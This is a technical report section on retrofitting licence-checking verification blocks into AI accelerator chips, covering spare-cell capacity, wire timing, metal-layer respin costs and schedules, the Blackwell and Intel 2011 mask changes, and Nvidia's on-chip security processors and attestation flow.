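Much of the space for these cells adds little to the chip's area, because manufacturing requires an even density of shapes and designers have to fill the gaps in a layout anyway. *Integrated circuit (IC) design methods using engineering change order (ECO) cell architectures* (Correale, Bultmann and Goodall, 2020), a Qualcomm patent, describes an order for filling them. The software first places decoupling capacitors, which steady the supply voltage, and builds them from change-order cells where those cells fit. It then adds change-order cells that have no present function and fills the remaining space with plain filler. Before placing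 a cell, it can check whether existing wires in the low metal layers would block later connections.

The background to the patent is the 7-nanometre process, where a chip with 15 metal layers may need more than 80 masks. It therefore shows how Qualcomm, a leading designer, has approached the problem on a fairly modern process, but not how many cells the company puts in its products.

Wadhwa and Gupta point out that a capacitor converted into a logic gate no longer steadies the supply voltage. Engineers may have few capacitors to spare around an accelerator's matrix units, which draw a lot of power.

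According to Siemens' *A cure for ECO headaches?* (2022), layout tools can choose filler cells so far away that the added wires cause new timing faults. Siemens' tool searches only within a set distance and rejects any change that would cause a timing fault.

### How far one block would spread

Petrie's block has under 40,000 transistors, or about 10,000 gate equivalents. If spare cells lie evenly across the chip at a density of d per square micron, a circle of radius r contains πr²d of them. The radius that holds N cells is therefore

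r = √(N / πd).

If there are 0.1 spare cells per square micron, 10,000 cells lie within about 180 microns of a given point. The number needed is probably lower, since a flip-flop counts as several gate equivalents but uses only one spare cell.

The supply of flip-flops may be tighter. Suppose the block needs 1,500 of them, enough for a 128-bit random number, a 512-bit signature and a few 256-bit intermediate results. If one spare cell in ten is a flip-flop, the radius grows to about 220 microns.

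The spare-cell density and the flip-flop share are both assumptions. As a rough check on the density, the H100 has 80 billion transistors on an 814 mm² die, or about 25 gate equivalents per square micron. At 0.1 spare gate equivalents per square micron, about 0.4% of the gates would be spares, within the 1% that Chang, Markov and Bertacco reported for CPUs. That 1% would correspond to a density of 0.25.

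Wadhwa and Gupta's NXP chip suggests a much lower figure. It has 44,500 spare cells, and one block would use more than a fifth of them. If the chip measures 50 square millimetres, which is a guess, the density is about 0.001 spare cells per square micrometre. Newer processes fit more cells into the same area, so the same policy on a current accelerator might give about 0.01.

| Spare cells per square micron | Radius for 10,000 cells | Radius for 1,500 flip-flops if they are 5% of spares | 10% | 20% |
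|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,780 microns | 3,090 | 2,190 | 1,550 |
| 0.01 | 560 | 980 | 690 | 490 |
| 0.1 | 180 | 310 | 220 | 150 |
| 0.25 | 110 | 200 | 140 | 100 |

The larger of the two radii determines the size of the block. Because the radius varies with the inverse square root of density, a tenfold drop in density only about triples the radius.

Gate-array filler could greatly improve these figures. Petit and Challier used it to fill half the free space in a 40-nanometre circuit. The filler covered 11.6% of the area, and clusters large enough to form any cell in the library covered 6.87% of the core. With the H100's average density and Shah's 75% area penalty, those clusters would supply about one gate equivalent per square micron, enough for the whole block within 60 microns. The filler would also remove the separate limit on flip-flops. An accelerator may have less free space,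 but gate-array filler is still the most favourable case for adding a block in metal.

### What the distance does to timing

The delay of a plain wire grows with the square of its length, because a longer wire has both more resistance and more capacitance to charge. A standard approximation is

delay ≈ 0.4 × R × C × L²,

where R and C are the resistance and capacitance per micron and L is the length. Assume 10 ohms and 0.2 femtofarads per micron, plausible values for a middle metal layer. A 40-micron wire then takes about 1 picosecond, a 180-micron wire 26, and a 560-micron wire 250. One tick of a 2 GHz clock lasts 500 picoseconds. Wires in the lowest layers are thinner and could be several times slower.

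Engineers can split a long wire with buffers so that its delay grows only in proportion to its length, but each buffer uses another spare cell.

These delays are tolerable inside the block, because checking a signature may take many thousands of ticks anyway and the block can run on a slower clock. They matter much more at the connection to the matrix unit, because even a path with 2.6 picoseconds to spare, like the one in the IBM macro described earlier, has no room for a 26-picosecond wire. Putting the last flip-flop and the AND gate right next to the matrix unit solves this. The auth bit can then travel from the block in several steps and harmlessly arrive a few ticks late.

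Scattering also makes the block's internal wires longer. At a density of 0.1, the 10,000 gates spread over about 250 times the area they would need if packed together, so wires between neighbouring gates are about 16 times as long. All these wires have to fit into the space left by the chip's existing wiring.

The flip-flops also need a clock signal. Petit and Challier show that engineers can supply one on a small scale. On a 65-nanometre automotive chip, engineers replaced a module after the masks were made, using 25 logic gates and six flip-flops made from gate-array cells, and the timing of the main clock barely changed. A verification block would need 250 times as many flip-flops.

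### Thousands of copies

Petrie's full design embeds thousands of blocks in each chip, not just one. Each block controls a small but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data packets. An attacker normally needs to succeed only once, but this design is meant to force an attacker to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

Every block powers on with an allowance of zero, so the chip can't work until licences arrive. Petrie chose this because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded or disconnected from the internet.

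At 0.1 spare cells per square micron, an H100-sized die would have about 81 million spare cells, including 8.1 million flip-flops. Using every flip-flop would provide enough for 5,400 verification blocks. But memory arrays and input/output circuits contain few spare cells, so if half the die is ordinary logic, the number falls to 2,700. If the density is also 0.01 instead of 0.1, it falls to 270. The NXP chip could hold two blocks. All of these totals assume that no flip-flops are kept for bug fixes, which spare cells are meant for.

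If gate-array filler covered as much as half the die, at one gate equivalent per square micron, it would have enough transistors for 40,000 blocks. Wiring would then probably be the limit. Ten thousand blocks contain 100 million gates, and each block needs a clock, a connection to the circuit it controls, and a path for random numbers and licences. Engineers would have to reroute and recheck most of the chip to save the cost of new transistor masks.

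A metal-only version is therefore more likely to have between one and a few dozen blocks, on signals the chip cannot work without, so an attacker would have far fewer circuits to defeat. Petrie also wants the security transistors right beside the essential logic, so that anyone who tampers with one risks breaking the other. Engineers using spare cells can do this only where those cells are already beside essential logic.

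### What new wiring cannot supply

Some parts of a verification block need special transistors or structures that spare logic cannot replace:

- **Memory arrays.** A compact memory uses its own tightly packed transistor layout. Engineers can store bits in spare flip-flops instead, but at six or nine tiles per bit, even one kilobyte would take about 50,000 to 74,000 tiles.
- **Fuses and antifuses.** These store a permanent value in each chip after manufacture. They need special structures and a circuit that delivers a high voltage or current to write them.
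- **Analogue sensors.** A detector for sudden voltage changes, which Petrie suggests as a defence against attacks that disrupt the licence check, may need transistors of particular sizes. So may temperature sensors.
- **A proven source of random numbers.** If the chip has none, engineers could try to build one from spare inverters connected in a loop.

The random-number source is the least clear-cut of these. Petrie cites a ring-oscillator design that uses only 70 transistors in ordinary gates. New metal wiring could connect spare cells into such a loop, but its randomness depends on small variations in timing, and spare cells with long wires between them may not behave like the published circuit. The team would have to measure the randomness on finished chips. The block relies on never producing the same number twice, because an owner could reuse old licences if the numbers repeated. With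 128 good random bits, Petrie puts the chance of matching a previously approved licence at about 1 in 10²⁵.

Without new fuses, engineers cannot use the change to give each chip its own private key. A metal-only block could still check licences, but it would need to connect to a private key already on the chip to sign statements about that chip.

Petrie describes variants of the block that avoid some of these parts, but most of the variants need others on the list. A block without a random-number generator would use antifuses to count its licences, which would take about 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years. A block without cryptography would need around 10,000 antifuse bits for a shared secret. The main design, with its hardwired public key, is the best suited to a metal-only change.

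### Boot code in a metal-programmed ROM

A chip's boot code is the first program that runs when the power comes on. Designers keep it in read-only memory (ROM), a grid in which each crossing holds one bit. In some ROMs, the transistor layers set the bits, so a metal-only change cannot alter them. In others, metal links or vias (vertical connections between layers) set the bits, and engineers can change the boot code by replacing the mask for that layer, without using any spare cells.

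*Ankhdjet* (2026) shows how little of a design such a change can affect. Its chip design stores an AI model's weights in ROM. The developers took the design through signoff twice, with different weights each time, and the two versions differed only in the shapes that program the ROM.

Engineers could use this to add boot code that checks a licence before the chip starts, or that refuses to load firmware without the verification functions. They could also replace a public key stored in the ROM, for example if a different body takes over the licensing.

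The size of the ROM doesn't change, so the new code has to fit into unused space or replace something else. The code can also read only what its processor can already read. If no wire carries the matrix unit's activity to that processor, engineers still need spare cells to make the connection. Boot code finishes within moments, so continuous metering would need firmware or a circuit that keeps running afterwards.

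### Reserving space before anyone has decided

A company that thinks it may need a verification block later can prepare for one before the RTL is frozen. The simplest preparation is to add a connection point, an AND gate in the matrix unit's enable path with its second input tied to 1 so that it has no effect. The layout tools then account for the gate's delay from the start, and a later change only has to reconnect that input.

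The block itself could go into a reserved gate-array area, which by Shah's figures would take 1.35 to 1.75 times the area of ordinary gates. On an H100-sized chip, one block would need less than a thousandth of a square millimetre, and 10,000 blocks would need 0.7–0.9% of the die. The company and the regulator could wait until after tapeout to settle the block's function. Its gates would sit close together, which avoids most of the wire delay. The company would still have to design and test the block and buy new metal masks.

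Shah suggests a variation that needs no empty space. Designers build an optional feature from gate-array cells, and a later version of the chip replaces that feature with a different one. The new feature only has to fit into the old one's area.

Embedded programmable logic allows changes even after manufacture. It is a small FPGA inside the chip, and loading a new configuration file changes its function. Suppliers already license such blocks. Moyer reports in *Flex Logix Drops Chips, Sticks With IP* that Flex Logix stopped making its own AI chips to concentrate on licensing, and that its reconfigurable AI tiles, aimed at a 5-nanometre process, can load a new workload in 3 microseconds.

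On the rough assumption that programmable logic needs 30 times the area of fixed gates, one programmable block would take only 0.0015% of an H100, but 10,000 would take 15%. A chip could therefore realistically include one or a few such blocks, but not thousands. The chip would also have to check a signature on each configuration file, or the owner could remove the block by loading an empty file.

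The last option is to include the complete block and leave it dormant until someone switches it on. This takes the least area and needs no new masks later.

| Provision | Area compared with ordinary gates | 10,000 blocks on an H100-sized chip | Work left after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved gate-array area | 1.35–1.75 times | 0.7–0.9% | Design and test the block; make new metal masks |
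| Embedded programmable logic | About 30 times (assumed) | 15% | Design and test the configuration; load it onto each chip |
| Dormant block | The same | 0.5% | Switch the block on; supply firmware and licences |

A dormant block saves the most time later but requires the most work early. The team has to finish and test it before the RTL freeze and ensure that a fault cannot activate it by accident. The company must also choose whose public key goes into the block, possibly before any licensing body exists. With a metal-programmed ROM, it could change the key in a later stepping. With antifuses, it could choose the key after manufacture, but Petrie prefers hardwiring because someone could write the wrong key to antifuses, by mistake or on purpose.

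## What a metal-layer respin costs and how long it takes

A company that builds a verification block from spare cells after tapeout has to order new metal masks and run wafers through them. The delay is the sum of six terms:

delay = patch + masks + remaining layers + packaging + testing + requalification.

"Patch" is the time engineers need to design and check the change. "Requalification" is the time system builders and customers need to approve the revised chip. The total is the sum of the terms because each step depends on the result of the one before, although a company can overlap some steps if it accepts the risk of wasted work.

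### The patch and the masks

The patch can take days or months. In 2011, Intel engineers took a few days to trace a fault and devise a repair that disconnected one transistor. A change that adds gates takes longer, and Siemens warns that engineers often need several rounds because their first attempts don't work in the layout. For a verification block, two to eight weeks is a reasonable assumption if a supplier has already finished and tested the block and the chip has enough gate-array cells. If someone still has to write the block, the patch could easily become the longest part of the schedule.

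Mask making is faster. Semiconductor Engineering's 2017 *Survey* of mask makers found an average turnaround of nearly 12 days for the 10- and 7-nanometre processes, compared with 6 days at 28 nanometres. Its 2019 figures give an average of 11 days at about 7 nanometres. Masks for the finest layers of current chips, which are made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, probably take longer. In a survey reported by Semiconductor Digest (2022), 70% of industry experts expected EUV masks in 2024 to take longer than the most advanced masks of the older type took in 2022. The upper metal layers have wider wires and need simpler masks, so one to two weeks is a fair range for a metal-only change.

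### Processing the layers

The longest delay outside the company's control is usually the time wafers spend in the factory. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, and 0.8 days for the best factories. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts about 81 masks in a modern 5-nanometre design at TSMC. At the average speed, a wafer of that design takes about 81 to 122 days, or 12 to 17 weeks.

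*The EDA Primer* (Wong and colleagues) gives two figures that seem to conflict, 3 to 4 months for fabrication and 8 to 12 weeks from tapeout to first silicon. The longer figure matches the calculation for 81 masks. The shorter one has to include about two weeks of mask making, which leaves 6 to 10 weeks for processing. To process 81 layers in that time, a factory would have to average 0.5 to 0.9 days per layer, which is about as fast as the best factories or faster. The shorter figure therefore fits older processes with fewer masks, or wafers that get priority. For a current accelerator at normal speed, 3 to 4 months is the safer estimate. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) similarly gives 120 days as typical for a 2-nanometre process.

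Wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting for machines, according to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated, so priority makes a large difference to how long they take. A customer can pay for a "hot lot", a batch that goes to the front of each queue, and Wong and colleagues report that this saves several weeks. This works for the few wafers that engineers need for testing, but not for a whole product, because the hot lots would end up queueing behind one another.

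Factories may also get faster. Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, promises to make ordinary 2-nanometre wafers in 50 days and hot lots in 15, but it doesn't plan to start mass production until 2027. A factory that achieved these times would cut about ten weeks from a full respin.

### Holding wafers before the first changed layer

A metal-only change saves the most time if the foundry is already holding wafers with finished transistors and no wiring. Each metal layer needs at least two masks, one for its wires and one for the vias below them. A high-performance AI processor with 19 metal layers therefore needs at least 38 masks for its wiring, a little under half of its 81 masks. The held wafers can go through those 38 masks in 38 to 57 days. Starting from bare silicon would take six to nine weeks longer.

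The saving depends on the lowest layer that changes, because the foundry must still add every layer above it, even those that haven't changed. If engineers change only the next-to-last of 19 metal layers, wafers held just before that layer still need four masks, which take 4 to 6 days. If engineers change the lowest metal layer, the wafers still need all 38 masks.

Adding a verification block would be one of the slower metal-layer respins. Engineers connect both gate-array cells and ordinary spare cells low in the metal stack, so the block would need wafers that the foundry set aside before adding the first metal layer, and wafers set aside later would not help.

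Once a wafer has passed the first changed layer, the foundry cannot practically strip the wiring and start again, so it has to finish the wafer as the old version or scrap it. The old chips may be worth little if the change repairs a serious fault, but if it adds a verification block, they work as well as before and their value depends on whether the rules still allow the company to sell them.

Holding wafers ties up money and reduces early supply, and the company has to set them aside before it knows whether it will need a change. A fault in the transistor layers would make the whole stock worthless.

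A company can also change the wiring while the foundry builds the transistors. According to Siemens, designers facing a tight tapeout date often freeze some layers before they have fixed every timing and layout fault. If a company sends the 43 base-layer masks first, the foundry needs six to nine weeks to process them. If the metal masks take one to two weeks to make, engineers could finish a wiring change four to eight weeks after the base layers start without delaying the first chips. This may be the cheapest way to add a block that narrowly misses tapeout, provided the base layers contain enough spare transistors.

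### The total delay

Wong and colleagues give 72 to 168 hours for the usual burn-in, a test that runs chips hot to expose early failures, and up to 1,000 hours for aerospace and automotive chips. Other factory tests bring the usual total to one or two weeks. The ranges for the patch, packaging and requalification are assumptions. The patch and requalification ranges are longer for a full respin because it repeats much more of the design work and leaves more to approve.

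| Term | Metal-only respin, with held wafers | Full respin | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2–8 weeks | 8–24 weeks | Assumed |
| Masks | 1–2 | 2–3 | Surveys of mask makers, with an allowance for EUV |
| Remaining layers | 5–8 | 12–17 | 38 or 81 masks at 1–1.5 days each |
| Packaging | 2–4 | 2–4 | Assumed |
| Testing | 1–2 | 1–2 | Burn-in times, with an allowance for other tests |
| Requalification | 2–4 | 4–8 | Assumed |
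| **Total** | **13–28 weeks** | **29–58 weeks** | |

So a metal-only respin would take about three to six and a half months, and a full respin about seven to thirteen months. If no wafers had been held back before the metal layers were added, a metal-only respin would take 20–37 weeks, or about four and a half to eight and a half months.

These totals end with the first qualified chips. Full production takes longer if the company waits for test results before it releases the rest of the held wafers. It can release them early, but a fault in the patch would then affect all of them. After designing a correction, the company would have to repeat every step from masks to testing, which takes another 9–16 weeks even if it still has held wafers.

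### What the masks cost

SemiAnalysis estimated that a full mask set costs hundreds of thousands of dollars for processes from 90 to 45 nanometres, more than $1 million at 28 nanometres, more than $10 million at 7 nanometres, and close to $40 million at 3 nanometres. The 3-nanometre figure is an older forecast, but it is consistent with the "tens of millions" that Wong and colleagues gave in 2026.

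At $40 million for 81 masks, the average mask costs about $0.5 million. The table applies this average to a chip with 19 metal layers and two masks per layer.

| Layers changed | Masks replaced | Share of the set | Mask cost | Processing left for held wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal 18 only | 2 | 2% | $1 million | 4–6 days |
| Metal 1–3 | 6 | 7% | $3 million | 38–57 days |
| Metal 1–5 | 10 | 12% | $5 million | 38–57 days |
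| All metal layers | 38 | 47% | $19 million | 38–57 days |
| Every layer | 81 | 100% | $40 million | 81–122 days, on new wafers |

The price of a metal-layer respin depends on how many layers change, and the processing time depends on the lowest layer changed. A small repair with spare cells can be cheap because it may need new masks only for the lowest metal layer, as Wong and colleagues describe, but the fab still has to build every layer above it.

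Adding a verification block would probably require changes to at least the lowest five metal layers. The lowest ones form and connect the block's gates, and metal 3 to 5 carry signals between cells in the same part of the chip. More layers will have to change if the block's wires must travel further or displace existing ones. Changing metal 1–5 would probably cost more than $5 million, because these layers include the finest patterns, which require the most expensive masks.

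These sums are small compared with the sales a delay could lose. If a three-month delay loses $2 billion in sales, a full mask set costs 2% of that. A company deciding whether to add a block would therefore worry mostly about delaying its launch.

### Testing a repair with an ion beam

Before ordering masks, engineers can try a wiring change on a finished chip with a focused ion beam, a very narrow beam of charged atoms, usually gallium. The beam knocks material away, so it can cut a wire. If the operator releases a suitable gas near the surface, the beam makes the gas deposit metal, which forms a new wire. The rest of the chip keeps working, so engineers can run it on a test board to see whether the change has the intended effect.

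The one-gate patch that lets a matrix unit start only when the auth bit is 1 would need three cuts and three new wires if a spare AND gate is nearby. An operator would cut the wire to the matrix unit's enable pin and the wires that tie the spare gate's two inputs to constants. The new wires would connect the old enable signal to one input, an existing register bit to the other, and the gate's output to the enable pin. Engineers could then set the register bit to 0 by hand and check that the matrix unit stops.

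Wong and colleagues note that this editing is slow, so engineers mostly use it to confirm changes they already plan for the next stepping. The operator edits one chip at a time and must dig through upper layers to reach lower ones. The new wires also have different electrical properties from the ones the foundry will make, which limits what engineers can learn about timing from the test.

A block of 10,000 gates would need tens of thousands of new connections, far too many to make with the beam. Engineers could use the beam to test the block's connection to the matrix unit, but would have to rely on simulation and emulation for the block itself. The company could run the first complete test in silicon only after paying for the masks and waiting for the wafers.

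### Nvidia's Blackwell mask change

The closest public example of such a respin on an AI accelerator is Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper design. In early August 2024, The Information reported that design flaws would delay Blackwell shipments by three months or more.

Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) gave the most detailed account of the cause in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*. They described the package as the first high-volume product to use a new TSMC method in which small "bridge" dies carry signals between the larger ones. The package's materials expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp it. They reported rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the bridge dies, the top few metal layers of the Blackwell die and the layout of its solder contacts. They considered this a primary cause of a delay of several months, but added that TSMC also lacked enough capacity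 for the new packaging.

Nvidia confirmed part of this on 28 August. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said in written comments reproduced by The Next Platform (2024) that Nvidia had changed the GPU mask to improve production yield, the share of chips that work. Nvidia had shipped samples in its second fiscal quarter, which ended in late July, and planned to begin the production ramp in the fourth, which ran from late October to January. It expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the fourth quarter. *Nvidia blows past expectations with record Q2 earnings but shares fall* (Oreskovic, 2024) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that the mask change was complete and that "there were no functional changes necessary". In October, HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed* quoted Huang as taking full responsibility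 for a design flaw that had left the chip working but lowered its yield.

Nvidia has not said which masks it changed, and Data Center Dynamics (2024) noted that the company gave no further detail of the repair. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, cited a local newspaper's report that the problem was in the metal layers, was resolved by July and did not require a new tapeout. This matches Patel and colleagues' account of where the fault was but suggests a smaller change than they described.

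According to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia's Blackwell fix to bust out billions in Q4*, Patel and colleagues' firm had expected the first production chips in the middle of the third quarter but moved its estimate to the middle of the fourth, a slip of about three months.

The delay formula predicts roughly that delay for a change near the top of the stack. If three metal layers changed, held wafers would have six masking steps left, which would take little more than a week. Adding the time for making masks, packaging and testing gives about 5–9 weeks, which leaves 4–8 of the 13 weeks for redesign and approval. This is only a rough check of the formula, because the bridge dies and the shortage of packaging capacity may account for some of the delay.

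Blackwell therefore shows that a leading company can change the masks of a very complex accelerator with a delay of about one quarter. But it's a poor guide to adding a function. Nvidia didn't change the chip's logic, so engineers had no new RTL to write or behaviour to test. Changes in the top few layers also leave most of the wiring and all the spare cells untouched. A verification block would change the logic, and the changes would start in the bottom layers.

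Nvidia also had a strong reason to accept the delay, since the old masks wasted many chips. A verification block offers no comparable saving.

### Intel's 2011 chipset repair

A simpler chip was repaired faster. In January 2011, Intel announced a fault in its 6 Series chipset, a support chip for its new Sandy Bridge processors, that could cause some disk-drive ports to degrade over time. Intel mentioned only a "silicon fix" in the announcement, but its executives gave analysts and reporters details that day. The Register's *Intel shakes off $1bn chipset flaw* (2011) reported from the call that the flaw was in the upper metal layers, that the lower masks would stay the same, and that many chips already in production could receive the change. Semico's *Intel Cougar Point Chipset Delayed But Not As Bad As It Looks* (2011) placed the repair in the next-to-last metal layer. Based on these two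 accounts, the repair almost certainly changed only metal layers.

The repair was also unusually simple. Intel's Steve Smith told Shimpi (*The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug*, 2011) that the fault came from a transistor that was left over from an earlier design and received too high a voltage. The chip no longer needed the transistor, so Intel changed the wiring to cut off its supply, which left the chip's function the same.

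Intel reproduced the fault and prepared the change in about a week. It stopped shipments on 30 January. It expected to deliver corrected chips in late February, four weeks after the announcement, and planned to be back at full volume in April, about two to three months after the announcement.

This was possible because Intel owned the factory, which had plenty of capacity and held wafers already processed to just below the changed layer. The 65-nanometre process also needed fewer and simpler masks than a current one, and the chip went into an ordinary package, while an accelerator needs scarce advanced packaging. Four weeks is best read as a lower limit for a metal-only change, and adding a verification block to an accelerator would very likely take longer.

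The costs came from the nearly eight million chips Intel had already shipped. Intel estimated $700 million for repairs and replacements, plus $300 million in lost revenue. A complete 65-nanometre mask set would have cost less than a thousandth of that total. Intel later resumed sales of some of the faulty chips to computer makers that agreed to put them only in machines the fault could not affect (Intel, 2011). A regulator could similarly allow accelerators made before a verification block was added to be sold for limited uses or to approved buyers.

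According to Shimpi, early versions of the chip did not have the fault, and Intel introduced it in the B stepping. The B chips passed Intel's own tests and those of its customers, and the fault appeared only in longer tests at high temperature and voltage. A new stepping can thus create problems that ordinary qualification misses, and a change that adds thousands of gates has more ways to cause them than one that disconnects a transistor.

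The Register also reported that an error in the memory-address circuits of AMD's Barcelona server processor had delayed the chip by six months in 2007. This was a functional fault, so the delay may be a better guide to a respin that changes logic, but a single case that old is weak evidence.

### How often chips work the first time

A company already planning a respin could add the block at lower cost, and most companies now need at least one respin. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. The great majority needed several rounds of manufacturing before production.

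Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that the first-time success rate was about 30% for many years, then fell to 24%, and then to 14% in 2024. The study changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so comparing 2024 with 2026 is more reliable than comparing either with earlier years. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* reports 320 participants on custom chip projects, with an especially large share working on processors and AI accelerators. If all of them answered this question, 5% is about 16 people.

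Nobody has established why the rate fell. Logic errors remain a major cause of respins, but Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) finds that firmware, safety and security now appear more often among the reported causes. It argues that failures increasingly come from interactions between parts that passed their own tests. A verification block that connects security circuits, firmware and the matrix units would add several such interactions.

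The survey suggests that an accelerator will very probably have at least one more stepping after A0. The published summaries don't include how many respins change only metal layers, or the lowest layer those respins change. These two facts largely determine whether a verification block could be added in one of them.

### Sharing a respin

If a company adds a block to a respin that is already going ahead, the extra delay is roughly

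extra delay = max(0, block patch − repair patch) + extra layers + extra testing.

The first term is zero if the block is ready before the repair, since the company has to wait for the repair anyway. The second is zero if the repair already starts at the lowest metal layer. In that case, the block adds some masks, engineering time and tests.

Sharing a respin saves little if the repair is like Intel's and changes only metal 18. Engineers can finish that repair in two weeks but need six for the block, so the company would wait four more weeks. Its wafers would then go through 38 masks after the change instead of 4, which adds five to seven weeks. In total, the block would delay the repaired chip by 9–11 weeks, not counting any extra testing. Any wafers waiting just below metal 18 would also be unusable for the new version.

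It is most convenient to add the block in a full-mask stepping that is already planned, because the block then adds nothing to the mask cost. The block still has to be ready when the new RTL is frozen.

If the block misses the shared respin, the company can make a separate one later. The loss then depends mainly on whether it can keep selling the old version. If it can, sales continue for most of the 13–28 weeks, and the company pays for masks and engineering and has to support two versions. If a rule bans sales without the block from a fixed date, the company loses every sale from that date until the new chips arrive. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in mid-2024 was about $26 billion a quarter, or $2 billion a week. A ban on one new product would cost less than that because some customers would buy an older chip instead, as Jack Gold, an analyst quoted by Fierce Sensors, expected them to do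 during the Blackwell delay.

A rule that applied from the next stepping, or that allowed sales of existing stock for a limited period, would avoid most of this loss but would let more chips without the block reach the market.

The company can protect its launch by ordering two sets of metal masks, one with only the repair and one with the repair and the block, and dividing the held wafers between them. If the block fails its tests, the version with only the repair still ships on time. The second set would cost roughly $5–19 million by the earlier estimate, which is small for a product whose delay could cost billions. The company would also have fewer wafers for each version.

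## Using security processors already on the chip

The remaining route, new firmware, needs no new masks or spare cells, but it is limited by the hardware already in place. Nvidia's current data-centre chips contain many parts of a verification block: a private key unique to each chip, circuits for making and checking signatures, protected storage for firmware version numbers, and several small processors.

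Nvidia built up this security subsystem over several generations. Nvidia says its data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), starting with the Volta V100, check that their firmware is authentic. The Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old versions, and defences against attacks that deliberately cause errors in the chip. Hopper, the H100's generation, added an on-die root of trust and a measured boot process, in which the chip records a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each piece of firmware it loads.

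Hopper also introduced full confidential computing, a mode that keeps a cloud customer's data secret from the company running the servers. Nvidia had first tried this on Ampere with firmware alone. Its GPUs already had a protected region of memory for copyrighted films, and the new firmware used a similar region for customers' data. The firmware kept the data secret but not the customer's code, and it could not stop an attacker from altering either.

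Full protection required new circuits, including one that hides most of the chip's control registers from the host computer. Nvidia's engineers requested these features late in the H100's hardware development, and the design teams managed to include them. It's unclear whether the RTL was already frozen. Even so, this may be the closest precedent for a late security addition to a leading accelerator, and it went much better than Microsoft's changes to Braga.

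### The processors inside an H100

Nvidia publishes little about how these parts work together. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed much of the system by intercepting messages between an H100 and its software and comparing them with Nvidia's patents (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

| Component | Present function | Possible use in verification |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Boots early and checks Nvidia's signature on the next processor's firmware | Blocks firmware that someone has altered |
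| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Starts the chip, manages its resources and agrees encryption keys with the driver | Count use and refuse work |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Has sole access to the device key; signs reports; checks and decrypts incoming data | Prove the chip's identity and state |
| Copy engines | Move data, encrypting whatever leaves protected memory | Protect data during an inspection |

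Nvidia said in a talk that the FSP handles attestation, but in its patents SEC2 does. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

The FSP boots first. Its boot ROM checks the FSP's firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip does too. The driver then puts the GSP's firmware in ordinary memory and sends the FSP its address, hash and signature. The FSP copies the first part of this firmware, verifies the signature and starts it. That part then checks and loads the much larger program that manages the GPU. Nvidia normally bundles the GSP's firmware with its driver, so it could distribute a verification function in a routine driver update.

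The GPU System Processor (GSP) looks like the best place for the verification function. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small processor cores and that the GSP can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. The GSP is also on the same die as the matrix units, which makes the signals between them hard to tamper with.

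### One attestation exchange, from challenge to reply

Attestation is how a chip proves to an outsider what it is and what firmware it is running. A regulator could use it, for example, to check whether a particular GPU in a foreign data centre is running approved licensing firmware. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a question on Nvidia's developer forum, lists the main steps in such a check, and Gu and colleagues supply the details.

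1. The regulator's computer, called the verifier, picks a random number n and sends it to the server that contains the GPU.
2. The driver on that server passes n to the GPU and requests signed measurements.
3. The GPU prepares a report with n and 64 measurement records, m₁ to m₆₄. Each record holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
4. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key and returns it.
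5. The verifier collects five certificates that link this key to Nvidia. The GPU's device key certifies the attestation key, and Nvidia's keys certify the device key. The verifier also asks an Nvidia server whether any certificate has lost its validity.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for that firmware version.

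The verifier accepts the report only if

certificates valid ∧ signature valid ∧ n received = n sent ∧ mᵢ ∈ Aᵢ for every i,

where Aᵢ is the set of approved values for measurement i.

The random number prevents the owner from saving a good report and sending it again after changing the firmware. Nvidia's attestation software has separate error codes for a wrong random number, an invalid signature and a firmware mismatch. The attestation key gives further protection because the chip derives it by combining a secret stored in its fuses with measurements of its firmware, so the key changes if that firmware changes.

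A successful check shows that the chip is genuine and runs known firmware. It doesn't show how much the chip has computed, who is using it or where it is. But a verifier that knows which firmware is running has more reason to trust what that firmware reports.

The same check can cover data-centre equipment other than GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes servers in which a verifier checks signed reports from the Intel processor and the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after its certificate chain passes. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* extends attestation to several network cards and to the switch chip that links the newest GPUs. A regulator could use these reports to check the equipment that connects accelerators in a cluster.

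However, the regulator would still depend on Nvidia for the reference values and the list of revoked certificates. Even Intel's verification service forwards evidence about the GPU to Nvidia's service and returns an error if that service is unavailable.

### Which functions need new hardware

The table sorts verification functions by the smallest change that could provide them on a chip like the H100. The placings are estimates because Nvidia does not publish the full list of signals its internal processors can read.

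| Function | Smallest change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proving identity | Firmware | Each chip already has a private key and a certificate |
| Reporting software state | Firmware | Measured boot already records the hashes |
| Checking approximate location | Firmware | The chip can sign a challenge while a server times the reply |
| Licensing by time or clock cycles | Firmware | A management processor can count ticks and refuse work |
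| Counting operations in ordinary mode | Firmware | Firmware can already read the performance counters |
| Counting operations in confidential mode | Firmware and a small metal change | The hardware turns those counters off |
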